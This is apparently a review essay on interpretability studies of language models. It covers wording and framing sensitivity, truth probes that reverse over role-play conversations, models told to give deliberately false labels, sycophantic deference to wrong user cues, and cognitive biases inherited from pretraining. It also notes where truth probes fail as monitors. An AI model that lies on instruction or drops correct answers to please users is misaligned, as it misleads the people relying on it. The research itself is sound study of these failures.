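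Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters. They argue, for example, that in a task with three competing labels, the inserted judgement gets spread among them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer in only 5.1 per cent of sentence-similarity cases, where the choice was yes or no. They acknowledge that the evaluator's activations might also depend on the format in some models. Steering the same components along a single direction changed outputs where inserting the whole pattern had failed, which gives their account some support. The evidence for a common judgement is strong in Qwen2.5-7B and mixed in the other models.

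Paraphrasing the instructions had much less effect on these circuits. The circuits for paraphrased prompts overlapped with the originals about as much as circuits traced from two halves of the same data, a baseline for noise. These results may differ from Franco and colleagues' partly because the analyses differed in their level of detail. Feldhus and colleagues combined many prompts and compared which components were connected, whereas the differences between single prompts in GPT-2 were largely in what passed along the connections.

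### A count that does not reach the answer

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) gives a small example of a model that may have the right information and still answer wrongly. Asked to count the word "apple" in a space-separated list of ten, Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, answers 14 if the prompt begins "Count the number of times" and 10 if it begins "How many times". Venkatesh tried five wordings and used the logit lens to read the leading number before and after layer 26.

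| Wording of the request | Entering layer 26 | Leaving layer 26 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" | 10 | 14 | 14 |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| List first, then the question | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Under the first two wordings, 10 is the leading number when the vector enters layer 26, but under the first wording, that layer's feed-forward network replaces it with 14. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly and then fails to pass it on to the answer.

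The top-ranked number is weaker support for this than it seems. The logit lens also ranks 10 first going into layer 26 when the list contains 11 or 12 apples, so the top-ranked number does not track the true count closely. Under the "tally" wording, 8 ranks first before and after the layer, yet the model still answers 10, so it can evidently reach a correct answer that does not rank first at that point.

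Venkatesh has better evidence from probes trained on the vector at the last token. At layer 26, the probe explained about 95 per cent of the variation in the count across lists of 3 to 15 words. But every list consisted entirely of the repeated word, so the count always equalled the length of the list, and the probe may have measured length instead. A related model, Qwen2.5-3B, counts ten apples correctly but still answers 10 when one of the ten words is "banana", as expected if it estimates length. Anyone using such a probe as a monitor would first need to test it on mixed lists.

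The feed-forward network in layer 26 contributes to the error. When Venkatesh set its output to zero for the list of ten, the gap between 14 and 10 narrowed, but the model still answered 14. When he replaced the output with its average from lists of different words, the answer became 11. The network also pushed towards 14 under the "How many times" wording, but less strongly (1.06 against 1.75), and the model still answered correctly. Venkatesh therefore places the trigger in earlier layers. Separating the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars reversed the push and restored the correct answer in this model.

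The model has to work out the count from the prompt rather than recall it as stored knowledge, but the example is still relevant to the difference between having information and using it. If the probe and the logit lens are roughly right, the model still represents the number 10 when the wording leads it to answer 14, so missing knowledge would not explain the error. The evidence comes from single prompts in small models, and Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B count the ten apples correctly with the same wording that Llama-3.2-3B gets wrong.

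## When a conversation reverses what a model represents as true

In most of the experiments so far, the two wordings differed by a word, a sentence or a paragraph. In a conversation, thousands of words can precede the same question, including the model's own replies. When Du and colleagues got models to accept a user's false claims, the answers alone could not show whether the models still represented the right answer internally. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, examined activations during longer exchanges, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

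### Measuring which answer looks factual

The researchers needed sets of yes/no questions in which "yes" and "no" were right equally often. Otherwise, a probe could appear to detect truth when it had only learned to distinguish the two words. They had a language model write questions on each topic, then rewrite each one to make the opposite answer correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. The generic questions covered basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and the model's identity, such as whether it is a large language model. Other questions concerned the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model experiences qualia (subjective conscious experiences).

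For each question, they ran the model once with "Yes" filled in as its reply and once with "No", and saved the residual-stream vector at that word. This let them compare how the model represented the right and wrong answers, regardless of which it would have given. They then trained a probe on 90 per cent of the generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and used the other 10 per cent to check it and to help choose a layer. The probe's weights define a direction in activation space. Its score φ(*q*, *a*) is higher the further the vector for answer *a* to question *q* lies towards the factual end of that direction.

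They summarised the results for a set of questions with a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻)],

where *a*ᵢ⁺ is the factual answer to question *i* and *a*ᵢ⁻ the non-factual one. Suppose the probe gives a score of 3 to "No" and −2 to "Yes" for the question about sound in a vacuum. The question then adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changed these scores to −1 and 2, the question would add −3, because the wrong answer would now lie closer to the factual end. The margin ignores any shift that affects both answers equally.

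The first version of the probe was unreliable when a user asked for false answers. In a short scripted exchange, the user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, and the model gives two, including that the Earth is larger than the sun. After the announcement, the probe separated true answers from false ones much less well, and after the model's two examples it ranked the false ones higher. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. The probe had plausibly learned to detect the answer that the context called for, which in ordinary prompts is nearly always the true one. The game is unlikely to have changed what the model had learned about physics.

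Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training data. To fit both versions, the probe needed a direction that separated true answers from false ones whether or not the game was on. They used this stricter probe for their main results.

### Two conversations and what they changed

One conversation was part of a published exchange with another model about that model's consciousness. The other was a scripted role-play in which the model explains the spiritual power of chakras, the energy centres of some Indian religious traditions, and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma wrote neither, but the researchers inserted both as though it had produced the model's half, then added the test questions. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

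| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe showed a similar pattern in the activations. Its margin stayed roughly the same for generic questions through both conversations but became negative for questions on the conversation's topic. By the end of the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly, and the wrong answers lay nearer the factual end in its activations. Accuracy on questions about the model's identity also fell, from 90.0 to 63.3 per cent, as might be expected after a script in which the model claims to be a god.

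The chakra result is easier to interpret than the one on consciousness. Lampinen and colleagues counted the model's denials of having experiences as factual, but whether it has experiences is a contested philosophical question. They included the chakra conversation partly because its answers should be less ambiguous.

Several checks make it less likely that the reversal is a technical accident. It appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could reliably separate true from false, starting a little over a third of the way through the network. It also appeared when the researchers held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as possible. An older method, which searches for a truth direction without using labels that mark which answers are true, gave similar results on the conversation topics, but it is weaker evidence because it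 often failed on general facts after a conversation too.

### A change of role or a change of mind

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, Gemma's representation of the consciousness questions swung back and forth with the side it was playing. Both sides had the same facts, and each message only added to a shared text. Gradual persuasion would probably have produced a slower drift in one direction.

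The researchers also added a final exchange to the chakra conversation, in which the user reveals that the model was being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier replies. This moved the representation of the chakra questions much of the way back, though the margin did not become positive. Unexpectedly, the margin for generic questions also shrank, while accuracy on them stayed at about 95 per cent.

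Stories had less effect than conversations. The model's representation of related questions barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model with Gemma's name becoming conscious produced a somewhat larger shift, but still a much smaller one than the conversations did. In both cases the user had asked for a story, so the model wrote about the claims without asserting them as itself. This may explain the smaller effect, but the stories also differed from the conversations in content and number of turns.

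Lampinen and colleagues interpret the reversals as role-play. On this view, the model continues the text in the voice of the character it has been given, and its activations are organised according to what that character would believe, while its underlying knowledge is unchanged. The swings in the two-sided argument and the partial recovery after a correction fit this account better than a lasting loss of knowledge. The weights also did not change, so a new conversation would start with the original representation.

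The probe may measure what the current speaker believes rather than what is true. Someone playing opposite day says false things while knowing the truth, whereas a character who sincerely believes in chakras takes their own false claims to be true. A direction representing "true according to the current speaker" would therefore stay the same during the game and reverse in the chakra conversation. It would not reverse for general science, because the character has no unusual views about sound in a vacuum. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts cannot distinguish this direction from one that represents truth.

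The reversals also varied with model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, while the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. Larger models may take on a role more readily, or the small model may have been worse at following a long conversation. The opposite-day result also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but the researchers could not test the rest because that model answered only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions correctly even without a conversation, which is close to guessing.

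The study covers few conversations and concepts. The main measurements are taken from the word "Yes" or "No" after it has appeared, so they cannot show that the representation caused the model's answers. Lampinen and colleagues also acknowledge that asking the question might change the role the model is playing, and that they have not identified the mechanism.

### Characters who believe false things

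If a truth direction followed the current speaker, asking a model to play someone from the past should make the direction mark that person's mistaken beliefs as true. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 15 historical characters, including Darwin. For each character, they compared false claims the character would probably have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" transmits light, with false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

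When a system prompt described the character, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as that character every time. The truth probe's scores for false claims the character would have accepted shifted toward true relative to its scores for other false claims, but they stayed close to those scores and outside the range for true claims. A separate probe for what the character would endorse had a direction almost unrelated to the truth probe's.

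This is evidence against the idea that any convincing role reverses a model's representation of truth. It does not directly contradict the chakra result, because the two procedures differ. The chakra script discusses the claims that the questions test, whereas a prompt that introduces Darwin does not argue for the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues also used different models and read the activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, although placing the statement in the model's own turn made little difference. Running both procedures on the same model would show which of these differences matters.

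Some training methods moved the probe's scores more than the prompts did. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning Llama on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the character's mistaken beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive form of character training raised them by 0.12. The largest shift, 0.28, was for false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. It occurred in models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, leads to much broader misbehaviour. Even after that shift, the claims averaged well below 1.

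A probe can also track a model's commitment to an answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answer to a trivia question was right, then applied it unchanged after the user's next message. The probe's score rose when the model switched to the right answer and fell when it switched to a wrong one, as a measure of truth should. But when the user asked again and the model repeated a wrong answer, the score rose for 79 of 80 questions. The pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B on questions the probe had not seen in training, but not for four other models, so it may be specific to Qwen2.5-7B.

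Some directions keep their meaning better. In turns 2 to 10 of the conversations in *Don't Ask* (2026), probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity could still distinguish between instructions to adopt opposite ends of each scale. The average scores drifted, most of all between the first two turns, but the difference between the two ends had the expected sign in all 32 combinations of model and concept and was statistically significant in 31.

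### Whether there is one truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that a model's truth direction depends on the layer, the task and the instruction, even without a conversation. This makes the reversals less surprising than they would be if a single direction served every kind of statement and prompt. The researchers trained a separate probe at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements ranged from simple facts about cities to arithmetic and counting.

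In the early layers, a direction that separates true sentences from false ones may not represent truth. Probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" separated true from false almost perfectly from layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B onward. But between layers 4 and 10, the same probes classified negated sentences almost exactly backwards, rating "Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had learned a pattern that depends on whether the sentence contains "not". By the middle layers, the probes worked on sentences with and without "not".

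Poulis and colleagues then compared plain statements with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They measured how closely the directions of the probes for the two formats aligned using cosine similarity, which is 1 when directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. For simple facts, the two directions were almost at right angles. Several differently worded instructions to assess a statement, however, gave directions close to one another.

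Two directions at right angles can carry the same information. If true statements cluster at the top right of a chart and false ones at the bottom left, either axis alone separates them. A better test is to train a probe on one kind of prompt and check whether it works on the other. Probes trained on plain statements lost accuracy sharply in certain layers when the instruction was present, though arithmetic probes were more robust.

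The controls suggest that the request to judge truth may not explain all of this change. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction was again close to the one for plain statements. "Answer:" probably leads the model to prepare a reply, so the probe may partly be detecting the coming "yes" or "no". The direction also changed, but by less, when the prompt began with a meaningless phrase or a request to read the sentence and still ended with "Answer:".

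Probes also failed on more complicated tasks. The researchers scored each probe by how well it ranked true statements above false ones, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. On statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, a probe trained on such statements scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57. Information about truth was therefore available for the longer lists, but not in the direction that worked for the shorter ones. They probed only the last token, so a more general representation could exist elsewhere.

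### Telling a model to lie

An instruction to lie is more directly comparable to opposite day. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. On simple affirmative statements, Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct label 97.1 per cent of the time under the truthful instruction and 10.3 per cent under the deceptive one. Other models complied less. When told to lie, Mistral 7B still gave the correct label 92.2 per cent of the time, and Gemma 2 2B fell to about 49 per cent, which looks more like guessing than systematic lying.

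Long and colleagues studied the activations of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found that probes could predict the instructed label under all three instructions. They infer that the factual signal survives and that later layers reverse the answer. This may be right, but the probes cannot establish it, because under an instruction to lie the instructed label is always the opposite of the truth. A probe that predicts one also predicts the other if its sign is reversed, so its success does not show which of the two the activations represent. They also trained the probes separately for each instruction, so the results do not show that one direction works for all three.

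They also used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a vector of activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. In Llama, the average features under the deceptive and truthful instructions differed most at around layers 10 to 16 of 32. The truthful and neutral instructions gave similar features throughout. A few features were active almost only under one kind of instruction.

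These averages include both true and false statements, so they mostly capture what the deceptive instruction adds to every prompt. A feature that responds to the word "dishonest" would produce the same kind of shift without any change in how the model represents Paris or France. To show that the representation of truth itself reversed, a researcher would need to apply one fixed probe under both instructions, as Lampinen and colleagues did with opposite day, and then change the activations to see whether the answers changed too. Long and colleagues did not run causal tests like the swaps in StateSwap.

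Together, the two studies help explain how a reversal can happen during a conversation. The direction that best separates true from false varies with the instruction and the task, so a probe trained in one setting can fail in another without any change in the model's stored knowledge. That is also a problem for using such probes as monitors. A probe that had stopped working altogether would give scores near chance, but in the chakra conversation the scores reversed for one topic and stayed reliable for general facts. This looks more like an organised response to the conversation than a probe failure.

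### Context as evidence

A model with fixed weights can change its answers abruptly as a conversation gets longer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) explains this by treating the context as evidence about a latent concept, a hidden property that would account for the text. For example, the concept might be that the speaker has a psychopathic personality. Each earlier answer that fits this personality makes the concept more probable, and the model answers the next question accordingly.

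The account starts from Bayes' rule. If *c* is the concept, *c*′ its absence and *x* the context, then

log [*p*(*c*|*x*)/*p*(*c*′|*x*)] = log [*p*(*c*)/*p*(*c*′)] + log [*p*(*x*|*c*)/*p*(*x*|*c*′)].

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the concept after reading the context. The first term on the right is the prior, the log-odds before any context, and the second measures how much better the concept explains the context than its absence does. Bigelow and colleagues propose that examples in the prompt add to the evidence, while steering shifts the prior by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Their full equation is

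log-odds = *am* + *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*).

- *b* is the prior log-odds of the concept.
- *N* is the number of examples in the prompt, and *γ* sets how much they count.
- *α* makes each further example count for less than the one before. If *α* = 0, they all count equally.
- *m* is the strength of the steering, and *a* converts it into a change in log-odds.

As in Huang's formula, log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50 per cent. In a simplified case with *α* = 0, suppose the prior log-odds are −4 and each example adds 0.5. The model reaches even odds after 8 examples, because −4 + 8 × 0.5 = 0. If steering adds 2, the log-odds start at −2 and 4 examples are enough.

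| Examples in the prompt | Probability without steering (%) | Probability with steering of +2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 11.9 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 50.0 |
| 8 | 50.0 | 88.1 |
| 12 | 88.1 | 98.2 |

Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but its effect on the probability depends on how high the probability already is. The first two examples raise the probability by about 3 points, from 1.8 to 4.7 per cent. Going from seven examples to nine raises it by 24 points, from 37.8 to 62.2 per cent. Someone watching only the model's most probable answer would see no change for seven examples and then a sudden reversal, although the evidence had been accumulating steadily.

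If later examples count for less, it takes longer to reach even odds. Setting the equation to zero and solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*)/*γ*]^(1/(1−*α*)).

If the prior is the same and *γ* and *α* are both 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, and the crossover comes after 64 examples. Steering of +2 reduces this to 16, a quarter as many, whereas the same steering halved the number in the first case.

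To test the equation, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. Three sets concerned psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two concerned nihilistic views. In each set, the answer that fitted the personality was "Yes" for half of the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model could not succeed by always saying yes. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 earlier questions with answers that fitted the personality. They combined these prompts with 33 steering strengths and averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples.

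For Llama 3.1 8B, the equation's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the model's probabilities at 0.98 on average, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The equation did about as well overall on Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 70B, although the correlation for crossover points was 0.91 for Qwen. Llama 3.1 70B began to match the personality after only a few examples. The equation also worked on a task where the model had to learn permuted labels for financial news sentiment, with a correlation of 0.96.

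These correlations are high, but the test was fairly easy to pass. The researchers fitted the four constants to each set of questions, and the steering strengths they left out often lay between ones they had used. The results support the shape of the curve, but predicting behaviour on a new concept would be a harder test. The data were also averages of output probabilities, so "belief" here means a quantity inferred from behaviour, and some other mechanism could produce the same curve. The equation failed under very strong steering, where the answers approached chance. It also covers only a concept and its absence, while a real conversation can suggest many roles at once.

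One of Lampinen and colleagues' experiments is hard to reconcile with the idea that steering adds a constant. When there was no prior conversation, steering Gemma along a particular direction just before the answer made it more likely to say "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same steering made it more likely to say "no" to chakra questions. After the consciousness conversation, it made "yes" more likely, as it had with no conversation. The direction came from general factual questions rather than a personality, so this is not a direct test of the equation, but it shows that the effect of steering can depend on the preceding conversation.

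Even so, the equation plausibly explains how representations can reverse suddenly while the model's weights stay fixed. A conversation in which the model has repeatedly spoken as a spiritual guide is strong evidence that its next reply should come from the same character. A correction is evidence for a different role, and the next message in a two-sided argument is evidence for the other side. None of this requires the model to lose a fact or store a new one. But Bigelow and colleagues tested lists of short answers, and nobody knows whether the representations in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations follow the same curve.

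In the equation, *b*, *γ* and *α* stay fixed while the model is in use, and only the context and any steering change. But those constants depend on the weights, so further training could make an unwanted role less likely at the start or reduce how much each example counts. Small changes in wording could similarly act as weak evidence about who is speaking and what kind of answer should follow. As with Huang's yes/no questions, they would matter most when the possible answers were already almost equally likely.

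## Whether the tendency comes from pretraining

Pretraining and post-training could both affect how strongly a model reacts to wording. Different instruction data might avoid sensitivity to framing that comes from post-training, but sensitivity that comes from pretraining is already there when a developer starts turning the model into an assistant. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) designed an experiment to separate the two effects and concluded that pretraining matters more.

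They measured 32 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement known from psychology. The framing effect is one of them. Each test compares a neutral control prompt with a treatment prompt containing something that should trigger the bias. In a test of anchoring, for example, the control asks what share of some equipment the model would allocate to a new project. The treatment first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. For 30 of the biases, including framing, the score for a pair of answers is

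*k*(*a*₁ − *a*₂)/max(*a*₁, *a*₂),

where *a*₁ is the answer to the control, *a*₂ is the answer to the treatment, and *k* is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the bias expected in people. If the model allocates 50 per cent under the control and 70 per cent under the treatment, the score is 20/70, or about 0.29. Scores run from −1 to 1, and the researchers averaged them over 1,000 pairs of prompts for each bias. They treated averages within 0.088 of zero as no bias. That margin allows for sampling error but not for the effect of ordinary rewording, so it is not a noise floor.

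### Swapping the instruction data

The experiment used two pretrained models with published training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each has a fine-tuned version with its own instruction dataset. OLMo's dataset, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's, Flan, is a collection of more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned each pretrained model separately on each dataset, a procedure they call *cross-tuning*. They ran all four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the training examples and the starting values of the new weights, producing 12 models.

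If biases come mainly from instruction data, models trained on the same instruction dataset should have similar biases. If they come mainly from pretraining, models built on the same pretrained model should have similar biases. To test these explanations, the researchers wrote each model's 32 scores as a vector, grouped the vectors in different ways, and measured how well each grouping fitted.

One measure was the silhouette score. For each model, let *a* be its average distance from the others in its group and *b* its average distance from those in the other group. The score is

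*s* = (*b* − *a*)/max(*a*, *b*),

averaged over all the models. It approaches 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and it is near 0 when a model is about as close to the other group as to its own.

Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups. An algorithm that searched for two groups without information about how the models were trained also scored 0.104. So the pretrained model predicts the pattern of biases better than the instruction data does.

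But the groups are weak, since models with the same pretrained model were only 11 per cent closer together than models with different ones (an average distance of 1.183, against 1.327). When the researchers represented each model by its scores on thousands of individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data also became statistically significant, with a silhouette score of 0.034, compared with 0.066 for grouping by pretraining.

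The same pattern appeared in six models that other groups had built from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, where the scores were 0.096 for pretraining and 0.014 for instruction data. The main experiment used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a much smaller set of additional ones, so it might have preserved more of the pretrained model's character. The six models had undergone full fine-tuning, which helps to answer that objection. However, six models are very few. There are only ten ways to divide them into two groups of three, so even the best division would come up by chance one time in ten.

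In this comparison, "pretraining" includes architecture and size as well as training text. OLMo and T5 differ in all three, and any of them could explain why their biases differ.

### The framing scores

The clusters combine all 32 biases, so they say little about framing in particular. The appendix gives the framing scores separately.

| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
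|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | Tulu-2 (its own) | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| OLMo-7B | Flan | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| T5-11B | Flan (its own) | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| T5-11B | Tulu-2 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The framing scores separate the two pretrained models much more clearly than the clusters do. All six OLMo runs scored higher than all six T5 runs. Swapping the pretrained model changed the mean score by at least 0.34, compared with at most 0.05 for swapping the instruction data.

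The original fine-tuned models complicate this because their order is reversed, with OLMo's scoring 0.35 and T5's, known as Flan-T5, scoring 0.44. Flan-T5 started from the same pretrained model as the T5 runs in the table and used the same source of instruction data, yet its score is four times their mean. The main differences are that its developers trained all of its weights on the full dataset of about 15 million examples, whereas Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA and a sample of 350,000. The way a developer fine-tunes T5 may therefore matter about as much for framing as the choice between T5 and OLMo. There is only one original Flan-T5, so some of the difference could be chance, but its score is well above those of all three runs meant to imitate it.

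To check whether their runs were good substitutes for the originals, the researchers compared the two sets of scores across all the biases. The correlation was moderate, at 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5.

### From "planted" to "fixed"

Even if the tendency begins in pretraining, it may not be permanent. Itzhak and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves a latent bias in the model, which fine-tuning brings out or modifies. They assume this bias and do not measure it directly, and the pretrained models showed very little bias in their answers.

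The clearest example is belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. One of its scores, belief-valid, measures how much more readily a model accepts a valid argument about real things with a believable conclusion than a valid argument about invented things. Before fine-tuning, T5 scored −0.03 and OLMo scored 0.04. The original fine-tuned version of T5 scored 0.50 and that of OLMo scored −0.32, so fine-tuning moved the two models far in opposite directions.

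In the cross-tuned models, the direction of the bias followed the pretrained model. OLMo averaged −0.20 with its own data and −0.23 with Flan, and T5 averaged 0.10 and 0.08. This is good evidence that something inherited from pretraining influences the direction. The size of the bias seems to depend on the fine-tuning method as well, since T5 scored 0.50 after full fine-tuning and about 0.1 after the lighter kind.

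Some biases reversed direction when only the random seed changed. OLMo's score for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight, was −0.68 in one run on its own data and 0.10 in another. It is hard to call a property fixed when it can change this much with the order of the training examples, although the framing scores were more stable.

The choice of datasets limits the conclusion further. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was designed to remove cognitive biases, so the experiment compares two ordinary ways of making a model follow instructions. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that developers may do better to address biases during pretraining than afterwards, but their results show only that swapping one general-purpose dataset for another is a poor remedy. They didn't test whether training aimed at the bias, such as consistency training, would work.

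The models are also small and old; T5 dates from 2019. Developers now put models through longer post-training, usually with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. None of the cross-tuned models went through reinforcement learning.

### Whether instruction tuning creates a bias or reveals it

All three researchers had earlier worked on a study that seemed to find the opposite. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on three biases and found that most were stronger after tuning. It didn't test framing, but it did test the certainty effect, which also concerns risky choices. People often accept a lower expected payoff to get a sure thing. They may prefer a certain $3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent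 chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $3,000.

On this bias, the pretrained versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral scored 0.00, 0.09 and 0.03. Their instruction-tuned versions scored 0.24, 0.17 and 0.29, though the increase for T5 was not statistically significant. A later GPT-3.5 model, which was also trained on human feedback, scored 0.67.

The two studies are compatible if pretraining creates the tendency and instruction tuning makes it visible. But some of the increase in bias after tuning could come from how the researchers tested the models. Pretrained models continue text and may not treat a question as something to answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities these models gave to the possible answers, whereas the tuned models wrote their own. A pretrained model that doesn't treat the question as one to answer can look unbiased because its choices are close to random.

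When the researchers added a few unrelated choices to Mistral's prompt to demonstrate the format, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, the pretrained model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without examples. Mistral evidently had the tendency before instruction tuning and needed only a clearer format to show it. The other pretrained models still showed little bias with examples, so the format does not explain every increase.

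In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined the problem more directly. They used cues, such as "I think the answer is B" where B is wrong, instead of different descriptions of the same facts. When they tested six pretrained models and their tuned versions in chat format, tuning seemed to make four of them more likely to give up a right answer. However, four of the six pretrained models rarely answered correctly in that format, so they had few right answers to give up. In plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of the four models where it had appeared.

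Plain text isn't equally natural for pretrained and tuned models either, because tuned models rarely see it. For this reason, *Principled Under Pressure* (2026), which studies whether models act on their own moral judgements, treats its plain-text result for a pretrained model as only descriptive.

Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence from an intervention. They fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 200 ordinary examples of an assistant answering requests, none of which contained a cue. In chat format, the model then followed wrong cues at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. The 200 examples are unlikely to have taught the model to defer to users, since none showed an assistant doing so. More plausibly, they taught it to treat the chat format as a conversation, and it then followed cues there as it already did in plain text.

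The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. In three tuned models, setting the activations of eight attention heads to their values without the cue restored 69 to 92 per cent of the correct answers lost when the cue was present. When the researchers replaced some of the weights in such heads with those of the pretrained model, the tuned model followed cues about as often as before, so the changes made by post-training must lie mostly elsewhere. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also reports that the relevant heads exist in the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, although those that carry a user's stated opinion have a stronger effect after tuning.

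### Newer models, stage by stage

Some developers now publish a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so researchers can see where a tendency grows. The usual order is supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning. Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of a cue increased between the last two stages in 12 of 13 comparisons. The effect also differed between two assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B with different post-training. A wrong cue raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 0.15 less in one than in the other. These results are evidence against the idea that pretraining fixes how far a model can be swayed.

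In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) followed Olmo-3-7B, a newer relative of the OLMo model used for cross-tuning, through the same stages. They gave it 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly, 30 times each. If one answer came up in more than 65 per cent of the replies to a request, they placed that request in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, to see whether the model still gave the same answer.

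Preferences that survived a change of wording were about as common after pretraining as after post-training, at 9.8 and 12.6 per cent of requests. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. Part of that rise occurred because the model became more repetitive, and so had a clear favourite answer to more requests. But among the requests where it had a clear favourite, the share of preferences that did not survive also rose, from 45 to 76 per cent. The wordings compared are not exactly equivalent, since a good butterfly for an invitation need not be a random one. Still, in this model pretraining accounts for most of the stable preferences, and post-training for most of those that change with the wording.

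A bias can also first appear in post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) traces OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options to preference training. A related model, trained to reason at length, went through the same sequence of stages with different data and did not acquire that preference.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, the work closest to classic framing experiments, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models choices between gambles, presented once as gains and once as losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to the change, and models trained for mathematical reasoning were not. The conversational and reasoning versions of Olmo-3-7B, Instruct and Think, behaved differently even though they were built on the same pretrained model.

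However, Ge and colleagues' test compares problems with different outcomes, so it is not strictly a framing test. One choice is between an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. Its counterpart is between an 80 per cent chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500. The researchers count a model as consistent if it reverses its choice, as someone who cares only about the average payoff would. A model that always avoided risk would take the certain option both times and count as inconsistent, although its preference never changed. With only three pairs of gambles, such a preference could account for much of the result.

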